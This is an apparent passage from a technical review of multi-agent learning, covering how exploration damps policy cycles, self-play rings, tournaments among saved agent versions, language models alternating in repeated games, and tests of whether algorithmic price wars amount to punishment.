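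*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) proves that the same holds for larger groups. Softmax learners in zero-sum games on a network converge exponentially fast, however many there are, if all of them explore. In the paper's two-agent version of matching pennies, exploration by one agent was enough for convergence. It is also enough for the raider and the defender, though their orbit then shrinks only half as fast as when both explore. In a network of seven agents where only three explored, some of the others ended up with different policies in different runs.

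Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, extend the analysis to games in which the agents' moves also change their environment. One of their examples is a matching pennies game with two states. The players swap roles whenever the state changes, which happens each time one particular player chooses heads. Without exploration, the result depends on how much the agents value future rewards:

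- At a discount factor of 0, the policies follow closed cycles in each state.
- At 0.5, the paths become more intricate.
- At 0.95, learning is chaotic. Changing the starting probabilities by 0.001 eventually produces a completely different path.

With an exploration strength of 0.1, the chaos disappeared, and at a discount factor of 0.95, all ten sampled starting points led to the equilibrium. A chase can be irregular as well as periodic, so an unpredictable sequence of attacks doesn't rule one out.

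Geng and colleagues interpret exploration as forgetting. Without exploration, an advantage from the distant past counts as much as a recent one. With exploration strength η, an old advantage loses most of its influence after about 1/η units of learning time, so the agents stop responding to conditions that no longer hold.

The damping comes from this forgetting, not from the random moves. If the raider and the defender used the original update rule but made a fraction ε of their moves uniformly at random, each agent's advantage would be multiplied by 1 − ε. The chase would slow by the same factor, from 628 updates per lap to 698 at ε = 0.1, but the orbit would not shrink.

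### Exploration in echoes and in chases

Raising the temperature of softmax exploration makes echoes start more often between two tit-for-tat agents, but it makes the swings between the raider and the defender smaller. Without exploration, two cooperating tit-for-tat agents would have no accidental defections to retaliate against, while the raider and the defender would keep cycling.

If hostility fades as the temperature rises, that is some evidence that the policies are chasing each other. It isn't conclusive, because sampling error can keep a damped cycle going, as it does in Galla's model.

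Hostility may also fade because exploration has moved the agents out of a stable conflict. Geng and colleagues show this in a prisoner's dilemma where any defection ruins the environment. Both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each round. With a discount factor of 0.9 and weak exploration, about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation and the rest to lasting defection. With moderate exploration, all of them led to cooperation. Stronger exploration reduced cooperation because it weakened the agents' preferences for both cooperating and defecting.

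### Chasing in the prisoner's dilemma

Policies can also chase each other in games that aren't zero-sum. Suppose instead that the raider gains 5 from a successful raid, loses 1 from a failed one, and gets nothing for staying away. The defender loses 1 if it is robbed and 0.2 whenever it posts a guard, who stops any raid. These payoffs don't add up to zero, but the policies still circle because more raids make guarding more attractive, while more guards make raiding less attractive.

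The two players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma face the same incentives. Kianercy and Galstyan's analysis implies that softmax learners then settle without circling. But they assume that an agent updates the values of all its actions at the same rate, which ordinary Q-learning does not do. Goll and colleagues find that ordinary Q-learners can therefore chase each other even in the prisoner's dilemma.

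The agents use the textbook payoffs, a learning rate of 0.01, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. In one run, they started with cooperation probabilities of 90% and 70% and cooperated for about two million rounds. Cooperation then collapsed. One agent defected almost all the time for a period, and then the agents settled into permanent oscillation. In another run, with starting probabilities of 50% and 48%, the oscillation began after about 70,000 rounds.

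The mechanism is easiest to follow from the point where one agent, B, almost always defects:

1. The other agent, A, has values that approach 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. At a temperature of 1, A therefore cooperates about 27% of the time.
2. Given A's behaviour, B's values should approach 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting, and B should cooperate about 22% of the time. But B so rarely cooperates that its value for cooperating takes a very long time to rise.
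3. When B finally cooperates more, A earns more from either action. A defects more often than it cooperates, so its value for defecting rises faster, and A almost stops cooperating.
4. B now earns less from either action. Its value for defecting falls faster, because B still defects more often, so B cooperates even more. The agents have swapped roles, and the process starts again.

The discount factor matters because each action's value includes expected future rewards. At γ = 0.8, this future part is four times the best reward the agent can currently expect per round. It is the same for both actions, so it would not affect the agent's choice if both values were up to date. When one value lags behind, the agent temporarily treats the difference as a reason to prefer one action. At a temperature of 1, the oscillations appear above a discount factor of about 0.75. Below that, each agent settles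 into cooperating about 23% of the time.

In the record, one agent exploits the other for a while and then the other exploits it back, which looks like retaliation. But these agents have no memory of the previous round, and a single reward moves one value estimate only 1% of the way to its new target, so a defection can't be a direct response to the one before it.

This oscillation is an exception to the rule that softmax exploration damps a chase. The temperature is constant, and softmax contributes to the oscillation by making one action so rare that the agent's estimate of its value goes out of date. Goll and colleagues suggest learning from batches of rounds, adjusting the learning rate for how often the agent takes each action, or switching to a rule such as epsilon-greedy. They regard all of these as treating a symptom of the underlying cause, non-stationarity.

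A general guarantee against chasing has the same limitation. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that softmax learners converge in any game if every agent's temperature exceeds δ(N − 1), where N is the number of agents and δ is the most that one other agent's move can change the payoff of any action. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, δ is 4, because defecting earns either 5 or 1 depending on the other agent's move. At a temperature of 4, each agent would cooperate about 41% of the time, which is close to random. The guarantee also assumes that agents update the values of all their actions, so it does not cover the learners that Goll and colleagues studied.

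The required temperature grows with the number of agents. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023) derive a different condition for agents on a network, which depends on how many neighbours an agent has rather than on the total number of agents. Adding agents raises this requirement in a group where everyone interacts with everyone else, but not in a ring, because each agent still has two neighbours.

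### Self-play and strategies that form a ring

In self-play, an agent trains against itself or its earlier versions. Each version is meant to become stronger overall by learning to beat the one before. This works in games where every agent has a single level of strength and the stronger agent tends to win, but it can fail when strategies beat each other in a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

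Colonel Blotto is a game with many such rings. Two players each distribute 10 coins over three areas, and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. The player who wins more areas wins the game. For example:

- (4, 4, 2) beats (2, 3, 5) by winning the first two areas.
- (5, 2, 3) beats (4, 4, 2) by winning the first and last.
- (2, 3, 5) beats (5, 2, 3) by winning the last two.

An agent that learned to beat its latest version could cycle through these three strategies forever, beating its predecessor every time without getting any better.

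Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a simple model of this, the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and it beats any agent that it can reach by turning anticlockwise through less than half a circle. Its advantage is greatest at a quarter turn. Suppose every new version lies 30 degrees clockwise of the previous one, and the disc is large enough for it to win 70% of games against that version. An arms race could produce the same 70%. Here is how both histories would look, if the agents in the arms race follow the Elo rating model from chess:

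| Version | Wins against previous version | Wins against version 1, ring | Wins against version 1, arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% | 93% |
| 7 | 70% | 50% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 70% | 10% | 99.95% |
| 13 | 70% | 50% | Over 99.99% |

In the ring, version 13 is identical to version 1. A researcher who compared each version only with its predecessor would see 70% throughout and might report steady progress.

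The win rate against the latest version can rise while the agent goes in circles. Suppose each new version in the disc game takes a small step in the direction that most improves its result against the old one. That direction is always at a right angle to the line from the centre to the old version, so the versions circle and drift outwards, just as the raider and the defender do. With a step size of 0.1, a lap takes 63 versions, and the margin of victory over the previous version grows by about 87% per lap until the agent reaches the edge of the disc.

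Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that train new agents against a population of saved ones, giving each method the same training budget. They used Blotto and a related game, differentiable Lotto, where players place resources near customers. Self-play did worst in both games when judged by its final agent. When judged by every agent it had produced during training, it was slightly better than two of the population methods in Blotto and still worst in Lotto, though by a smaller margin. Self-play had evidently found useful strategies in Blotto that its final agent no longer used.

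Both sides in self-play have the same objective and come from the same learning process, so an escalating cycle between them is not evidence that they have misread each other. The cycle can look like an escalating conflict because each version learns an attack that defeats the last defence.

### Tournaments among saved versions

A researcher can tell an arms race from a loop by saving the agent at regular intervals and having all the saved versions play each other. The saved policies are frozen, so they don't change as they play. In an arms race, later versions beat all earlier ones, usually by wider margins against older opponents, while in a loop, a version beats its recent predecessors but loses to some older ones.

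Most training histories contain some of both. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part, in which differences in strength explain the results, and a cyclic part, in which every agent's wins and losses cancel out. The same split works for a tournament. Suppose version 2 beats version 1 by 20 percentage points more than an even result, version 3 beats version 2 by 20, and version 3 beats version 1 by only 10. Each version's rating is its average margin over all three versions, counting 0 against itself:

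| Match | Actual margin | Explained by ratings of −10, 0 and 10 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 against 1 | +20 | +10 | +10 |
| Version 3 against 2 | +20 | +10 | +10 |
| Version 3 against 1 | +10 | +20 | −10 |

The leftover margins form a perfect cycle in which version 2 beats version 1, version 3 beats version 2, and version 1 beats version 3. The agent has improved, but about half of each version's margin over its predecessor comes from this cycle.

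The method also works when the two sides have different roles. For example, we can save the raider and the defender from the 800-update cycle every 200 updates. The defender from update 200, when guarding peaks, beats the raider from update 0 but loses to the raider from update 400, which mostly stays away. That raider loses to the defender from update 600, which has nearly stopped guarding. The raider from update 800, which raids frequently again, beats that defender, but neither side has improved over the cycle.

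A tournament can miss a loop if it covers too short a period. In the disc game, version 4 beats version 1 90% of the time in the ring and 93% of the time in the arms race, a difference too small to detect in a few dozen games. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, an agent that seems worse than all the others may belong to a ring that the researcher has only partly observed. The number of pairings also grows with the square of the number of versions, so long tournaments take a lot of computation.

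### Partners from other training runs

An agent that keeps adapting to one opponent can end up badly prepared for others. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* by cross-pairing, or matching a trained agent with a partner from a training run that differed only in its random seed. In laser tag, one of the games they used, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, which sends the target back to a starting position.

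On the smallest map, agents that had trained together scored a combined 30.4 points per episode, while cross-paired agents scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. The loss was greater on larger maps, where the agents could see less of what was happening:

| Map | Loss with separately trained pairs | Loss after training against saved policies |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Middle | 62.5% | 8.2% |
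| Largest | 71.7% | 15.0% |

The last column shows the effect of training against a mixture of saved policies instead of only the latest one. An agent trained this way can't specialise in one opponent's current habits, because it may face an older policy in the next episode. At test time, these agents also chose among several of their own saved policies. When Lanctot and colleagues tested only the most advanced policy, the losses were 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%, so most of the improvement came from training against the mixture.

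The loss was only 0.3% in a game of collecting apples and 2.2% in one where both agents had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games didn't require the agents to coordinate.

Since every point in laser tag is a successful attack, agents that had trained together attacked each other successfully more often than agents from different runs did. They may have learned to exploit each other's habits, though the original pairs alone could give the impression of a feud. Cross-pairing shows that the rate of successful attacks depends on the partner, but it doesn't show that the policies were cycling. Two agents could also have settled into habits that suit only each other and stopped changing. Distinguishing cycling from settled habits would take a tournament among versions saved at different times in the same run.

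## Alternation that is not retaliation

Switching off updates stops a chase, because a frozen policy cannot adapt to its partner, but it doesn't stop every kind of alternation. Two frozen agents can switch between cooperation and defection for as long as they keep playing, and so can two language models, whose weights stay fixed during a game. This looks like retaliation, such as the echo between two tit-for-tat players, but the agents may not be punishing each other.

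### A rule that cooperates only after mutual defection

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in each of twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The rewards were fixed at 50 for exploiting a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The versions differed in the reward for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) and the discount factor (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95). Exploration faded during training, which ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The agents then played 1,000 rounds with exploration and updates turned off, as frozen pricing policies do in studies of collusion. In the main experiments, the agents remembered only one round, so the researchers could read each strategy directly from the Q-table.

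They compared the algorithms with people, using 240 new participants and data from earlier experiments. People cooperated more in all twelve versions, and the difference was significant in eight. The gap was widest at a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated in about 60% of rounds and the algorithms in fewer than 1%.

The strategies differed too. Where cooperation paid best, people mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Many algorithms learned a rule that people did not use, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects after everything else. Kasberger and colleagues call it win-shift, lose-shift. It was most common at a reward of 48:

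| Discount factor | Cooperation, algorithms | Cooperation, people | Algorithms using win-shift, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 68% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 89% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 88% | 64% |

Two agents that follow this rule cooperate in exactly half of rounds. This is why the algorithms cooperated less at a discount factor of 0.95 than at 0.9, even though more patient agents have more reason to cooperate.

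Here is how such a pair plays, first undisturbed and then with one extra defection by A in round 4:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, undisturbed** | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| **B, undisturbed** | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| **A, extra defection** | D | C | D | D | D | C | D | C |
| **B, extra defection** | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |

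B makes the same eight moves in both games, so it would have defected in round 5 even without A's attack in round 4. In the disturbed game, the defection looks like punishment only because it follows that attack.

The rule never retaliates. After cooperating, an agent defects whatever its partner did. After defecting, it defects again only if its partner cooperated. Cooperation can therefore prolong defection. If A cooperated by accident in round 5, both agents would defect in round 6 instead of cooperating.

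Since A's extra defection earned 50 instead of 48 and cost nothing later, the rule is not an equilibrium. Kasberger and colleagues explain its survival by an outdated value in the Q-table. Take a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95. After mutual defection, an agent that cooperates reaches mutual cooperation, a state it visits every other round and values accurately at about 724. An agent that defects reaches the state in which it alone defected. It seldom goes there, so its value for that state may date from a time when both agents always defected, which is worth 25/(1 − 0.95) = 500. The two options then appear to be worth

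cooperate: 48 + 0.95 × 724 = 736,
defect: 50 + 0.95 × 500 = 525.

If both lines used the accurate value of 724, defecting would be worth 738, and the agent would abandon the rule. The alternation is therefore left over from training.

The agents that Bertrand and colleagues studied pass through the same rule between constant defection and win-stay, lose-shift. In Kasberger and colleagues' experiments, many pairs never got past this rule. When exploration stayed at 5% or more throughout training, the rule became less common and cooperation at the highest reward and discount factor rose from 60% to 92%. More exploration gives the agents more chances to correct the outdated value. Too little exploration therefore partly causes this alternation, whereas an echo needs an accidental move to start it.

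The pattern persisted with a longer memory. Some agents with a two-round memory learned to cooperate only when both players had defected in the previous two rounds, which produces a repeating cycle of two defections and one cooperative move.

Kasberger and colleagues first made the same two agents restart the game at random intervals, and win-shift, lose-shift remained common. When they then trained agents in groups of ten, with a new partner after each restart, the rule disappeared. Grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy, and cooperation stayed below 10% in all but two versions of the game. One likely reason is that win-shift, lose-shift becomes established when both agents start cooperating at about the same time, which is harder to achieve with nine possible partners. The larger groups also trained for longer, which may account for part of the difference.

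### Language models that switch every round

Kasberger and colleagues could look up in a table what each agent would do in every state. A language model has no such table, so researchers have to infer its rule from its moves.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. The models played four games in six settings, such as business or international relations, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. One hundred pairs played ten rounds in every combination, for a total of 19,200 pairs. The models were not told how long the game would last.

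All four games used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different arrangements. The last two columns give the share of adjacent rounds between which a Qwen agent changed its action:

| Game | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect | Switching, no messages | Switching, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 85% | 13% |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 13% |
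| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 93% | 10% |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 99.8% | 9% |

Across the four games without messages, 91.5% of Qwen's trajectories and 83.2% of Granite's switched action every round. Falcon and Gemma switched between adjacent rounds only about a third of the time, so how often agents alternate depends on the model.

The most telling result is for Harmony, where cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does, and mutual cooperation gives both players their highest payoff. Their interests do not conflict, yet Qwen agents almost always alternated, earning an average of 2.37 points a round when they could have earned 5.

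Random choice cannot explain this. Let p be the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates and ρ the correlation between its moves in neighbouring rounds. If p stays constant over the game, the switching rate is

S = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

An agent that chooses independently each round, cooperating with probability p, has ρ = 0. It cooperates and then defects with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so its switching rate is 2p(1 − p). This rate peaks at 1/2 when p = 1/2 and falls to 0.32 at p = 0.8. A switching rate above one half therefore requires a negative ρ, meaning that each move tends to be the opposite of the one before. Over ten rounds, an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has a 1 in 512 chance of switching every time.

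### Switching in step and out of step

A negative correlation could still come from retaliation, since two tit-for-tat players caught in an echo also switch every round. What separates the two cases is the phase, that is, whether the agents switch in step (CC, DD, CC) or out of step (CD, DC, CD). The patterns depend on the rule and on the opening moves:

| Both agents' rule | After opening with CC | After opening with DD | After opening with CD |
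|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Constant cooperation | Constant defection | Alternation out of step |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | Alternation in step | Alternation in step | Alternation in step, after one round of DD |
| Opposite of own last move | Alternation in step | Alternation in step | Alternation out of step |

Without accidental moves, two tit-for-tat players either repeat the same moves every round or take turns defecting while the other cooperates. A pair that keeps switching together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is therefore not playing tit-for-tat.

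Lorè and colleagues counted how many alternating pairs were in step in two games. In Harmony, both agents switched actions every round in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs, and 73% of those pairs were in step. In Snowdrift, the figures were 583 of 600 and 88%. Among the Granite pairs that alternated perfectly, 59% were in step in Harmony and 80% in Snowdrift.

A single rule, doing the opposite of one's own last move, accounts for both the pairs that switched in step and those that switched out of step. The out-of-step pairs could in principle have been retaliating, but the rule requires no response to the partner and no coordination. If every agent followed it and opened with a given action 84% of the time, 73% of pairs would be in step by chance (0.84² + 0.16²).

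The phase argument rules out only an immediate response. Two agents that copied each other's move from two rounds earlier could also alternate in step, and each defection would then be a response to an older one. The models could see the earlier rounds, so they had the information to do this. But this explanation is implausible in Harmony, where an agent that defects to punish its partner loses 3 or 4 points while the partner loses only 1 or 2.

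Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may simply avoid repeating their last action. Experiments without a partner give this some support. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked language models to simulate coin flips. A fair coin changes sides 3.5 times in eight flips on average, while most of the models changed about 5 times. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4 often alternated perfectly. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports a similar tendency to avoid repeating numbers in models trained to follow instructions. However, those prompts asked for randomness rather than a choice in a game. Layout can also matter, since one model went from alternating too often to alternating too rarely when Van Koevering and Kleinberg removed the spaces between flips. Lorè and colleagues did not vary how the prompt presented earlier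 rounds, so they could not separate this tendency from other causes.

Messages nearly ended the alternation in Qwen and Granite, but this may not mean that the agents had cleared up a misunderstanding. Lorè and colleagues changed only the latest message in recorded games and measured how Qwen's choice probabilities shifted. The partner's real message lowered the expected switching rate by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. The content of a message therefore affects Qwen's choices, but some of the steadying effect comes from text that has nothing to do with the partner.

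### Taking turns

Out-of-step alternation can also be a form of cooperation. Two players who take turns exploiting each other produce CD, DC, CD, DC, the same trace as an echo. Each averages (T + S)/2 per round, so turn-taking is at least as good as mutual cooperation if

(T + S)/2 ≥ R.

Many definitions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma rule this out by requiring R to exceed the average payoff from turn-taking. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) uses such a definition. The textbook payoffs meet this requirement, and so do those that Kasberger and colleagues used, where turn-taking earns 31 and the lowest R is 32.

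*How individuals learn to take turns*, by Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, describes a game in which both players can benefit from alternating. Two people repeatedly choose between a freeway and a side road. If both take the freeway, each gets 0. If only one does, that driver gets 300 and the other loses 100. If both take the side road, each loses 200. Taking turns on the freeway therefore earns each player an average of 100 a round. People often started by both taking the freeway and learned to alternate only after many rounds. In one 300-round game, regular alternation began after about round 220, and both players' earnings then climbed. An observer who counted taking the freeway as defection would have mistaken this cooperation for retaliation.

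The same can happen in a prisoner's dilemma with a large enough temptation. Helbing and colleagues give an example with payoffs of 500, 0, −200 and −300, in which each player averages 100 per round by taking turns and 0 by mutual cooperation.

Among the games that Lorè and colleagues used, only Snowdrift makes turn-taking as good as mutual cooperation, with an average of 3 for each. Switching in step earns half as much there. In Harmony the order is reversed, and switching in step earns 2.5 against 2 for switching out of step. Agents that took turns on purpose should therefore be out of step more often in Snowdrift. Both models did the opposite:

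| Share of perfectly alternating pairs that were out of step | Snowdrift | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12% | 27% |
| Granite | 20% | 41% |

Other experiments also found little turn-taking among language models. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People often solve this game by alternating, but GPT-4 did not, even though it could predict the moves of a partner that did. In the negotiation games of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), the agent with the higher reward changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and kept changing over four rounds 2.2% of the time.

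Where turn-taking earns agents more reward than mutual cooperation, an experimenter cannot distinguish it from an echo by the trace alone. One test is to make an agent cooperate when its turn to defect comes, so that both agents cooperate in the same round. Two tit-for-tat players would then go on cooperating, while two turn-takers would have a reason to start alternating again.

### Larger models and longer games

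It is unclear how far the alternation extends beyond small models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports average cooperation in each round of ten-round games for 25 models, including much larger ones. Averages can hide alternation, as they hide the cycles in Galla's model, but they limit how common it can be. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and 57% of the time in round 10. An agent that starts with cooperation and switches every round must defect in round 10, so at most about 43% of the Opus agents can have alternated this way. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, so it can hardly have switched.

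*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against alternation in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round of a harmony game, so they never switched. Three older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, which could result from alternation or many other patterns. But the partners were scripted, and each of the newer models played only 18 harmony games. These models also had to explain every decision, which put text between their moves, and even irrelevant text made Qwen switch less.

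Ten rounds, with nine chances to switch, are also too few to tell a lasting cycle from one that would fade by round 50. *The Memory Curse* (2026) ran games past 100 rounds, and one of its examples shows no alternation. In round 121, a Llama 4 model wrote that both players had "cooperated perfectly so far", but this is a single pair in a different game. A better test would have larger models play Harmony for several hundred rounds without being asked for explanations, and would report each pair's switching rate and phase instead of average cooperation.

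## Is a price war after a deviation a punishment?

Economists have studied apparent retaliation between learning agents most closely in pricing software. Two programs that set prices against each other often settle well above the competitive price. If an experimenter forces one of them to cut its price for a single round, the other usually cuts too, and both prices return to their earlier levels a few rounds later. Later experiments have found this pattern, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, even in agents that do not deter each other from undercutting.

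### The pricing game

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learners sell competing products. In each round, both choose one of 15 prices. A firm that charges pᵢ while its rival charges pⱼ sells

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) + exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) + 1],

where the 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to produce, so the firm's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. If each firm maximises only its own current profit, both charge 1.473 and earn 0.223. If they maximise their joint profit, as a cartel would, both charge 1.925 and earn 0.338. Keeping the price high corresponds to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and undercutting corresponds to defection.

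Each agent's state is the pair of prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states. The discount factor is 0.95. Exploration declines during training, and training ends once neither agent's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds. Over 1,000 sessions, the trained agents earned an average of 85% of the extra profit that a cartel would earn.

Economists call high prices collusion only if firms reward each other for keeping prices high and punish each other for undercutting. Calvano and colleagues tested for this by forcing one trained agent to undercut its rival for one round and then letting it return to its learned strategy. On average both prices fell and then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the deviating agent's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases.

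A short dip in both prices is enough to make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose both firms charge 1.78 and earn 0.32 each. A firm that cuts its price to 1.62 for one round earns 0.35, which is 0.03 more. If both then charge 1.54 for one round, each earns 0.25, which is 0.07 less than at the original price. In the experiment, rivals that had been charging 1.78 responded with an average price of about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut.

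Calvano and colleagues give three other reasons for treating the response as a punishment. After a small forced cut, both agents lowered their prices further in the next round, which would be odd if prices were drifting back to a resting point. Across different learning rates and exploration schedules, larger price cuts by the rival coincided with higher profits. Agents that gave less weight to future profits also earned less, with only 16% of the cartel's extra profit at a discount factor of 0.35.

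### Price wars after price rises

*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price rises also set off price wars. Raising the price is conciliatory in this game. If both firms charge 1.78 and one raises its price to 1.925, the other's profit for that round rises by about 23%. An agent that punished its rival for taking its customers would have no reason to cut its price in response.

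Epivent and Lambin also found that agents can settle on outcomes that are worse for them than ordinary competition, and that they penalise departures from those outcomes too. In these cases, the penalties cannot be a way to protect high profits.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that this is still collusion. A valid punishment rule may respond to any departure from the expected prices, including a rise. Under grim trigger, for example, a firm charges 1.78 only if both firms charged 1.78 in the previous round, so a price of 1.925 starts a price war just as a price of 1.62 does. But they admit that it is puzzling for agents to learn such a rule by trial and error.

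A rival that responds the same way to a price cut and a price rise is not responding to hostility in particular, although the reply is correct about what a punishment rule may do. An experimenter who forced only price cuts would miss this.

### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduce the game to two prices, the competitive price and the cartel price. That makes it a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.368, 0.338, 0.223 and 0.118, and they can examine all 256 strategy profiles. One of these profiles passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Firm 1 charges the low price only after it has undercut firm 2, while firm 2 charges the low price only after firm 1 has undercut it:

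| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1, forced to cut in round 1** | High | Low | Low | High |
| **Firm 2** | High | High | Low | High |
| **Firm 1** | High | High | High | High |
| **Firm 2, forced to cut in round 1** | High | Low | High | High |

In the upper two rows, firm 2 cuts its price after firm 1 does, and both then return to the high price. Firm 1 gains 0.030 in round 1 and loses 0.115 in round 2, so the cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.27. In the lower two rows, firm 1 does not respond. Firm 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 9% more in every round.

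The example is a better argument against inferring an equilibrium than against inferring retaliation, because firm 2 does retaliate when firm 1 undercuts it, which makes undercutting unprofitable for firm 1. Forcing each firm to deviate in turn would have revealed the asymmetry.

In den Boer and colleagues' simulations of the two-price game, about 53% of runs ended in profiles that were not equilibria, and 41% in win-stay, lose-shift. Both firms charged the high price in about 75% of rounds, so many of the high prices did not depend on an equilibrium with punishment. Den Boer and colleagues also object that Calvano and colleagues mostly report averages over sessions, which can hide sessions with a different pattern, and they recommend testing permanent price rises and cuts as well as one-round cuts.

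### Agents that punish themselves

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, removed the agents' ability to retaliate by letting each remember only its own last price. They still learned to charge high prices. When he forced one agent to undercut the other, the rival kept its price unchanged, but the deviating agent lowered its own price even further in the next round before returning to its original price. The deviating agent earned more in the round of the forced cut and less in the rounds that followed.

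An experimenter who looked only at the deviating agent's profits would conclude that its rival had punished it. Courthoud calls this pattern self-punishment. The pattern persists because exploration is rare late in training, so an agent that tries a lower price almost always returns to its learned strategy in the next round and doesn't find out what would happen if it kept the lower price.

Courthoud's experiment casts doubt on one of Calvano and colleagues' inferences. In their experiment, the deviating agent kept its price low in the round after the forced cut, although its rival's last price was still high. They suggest that it must have anticipated the punishment. In Courthoud's experiment, an agent did the same when there was no punishment to anticipate.

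Courthoud also retrained one agent while keeping its partner's policy frozen. The retrained agent found a more profitable strategy, whether the agents could see only their own prices or, as in the original game, both prices. Retraining brought no improvement when the frozen partner always charged the competitive price. The original strategies therefore did not deter an ordinary Q-learner that had time to explore alternatives.

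### Tests on 1,024 frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, combined several of these tests on the same agents. They trained 1,024 pairs in the game with 15 prices and then switched off both learning and exploration. The pairs averaged 0.67 on a collusion index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the cartel price, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

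The original result held up. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 1,006 of them both agents returned to their earlier behaviour, after 4.7 rounds on average. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to raise its price to the cartel level, the rival lowered its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51. A firm exploiting the higher price for only one round would have charged about 1.66, so short-term opportunism doesn't explain how far the rival's price fell.

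They then asked whether the return to high prices needs an explanation. Two frozen agents with a one-round memory can be in only 225 states, and each state always leads to the same next state, so the agents must eventually settle into constant prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 pairs, or 89%, all 225 states led to the same long-run pattern. Such a pair will return to that pattern after any disturbance, including one that changes both prices.

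For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of Q-tables with random numbers and gave them the same test:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Returned exactly to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds needed to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of long-run patterns per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| States leading to the most common pattern | 99.3% | 77.5% |

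A return is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely in a trained pair as in a random one, which makes it weak evidence that training has shaped the agents' behaviour. The speed of the return is better evidence. The comparison does not cover the rival's initial price cut, the part that most resembles retaliation.

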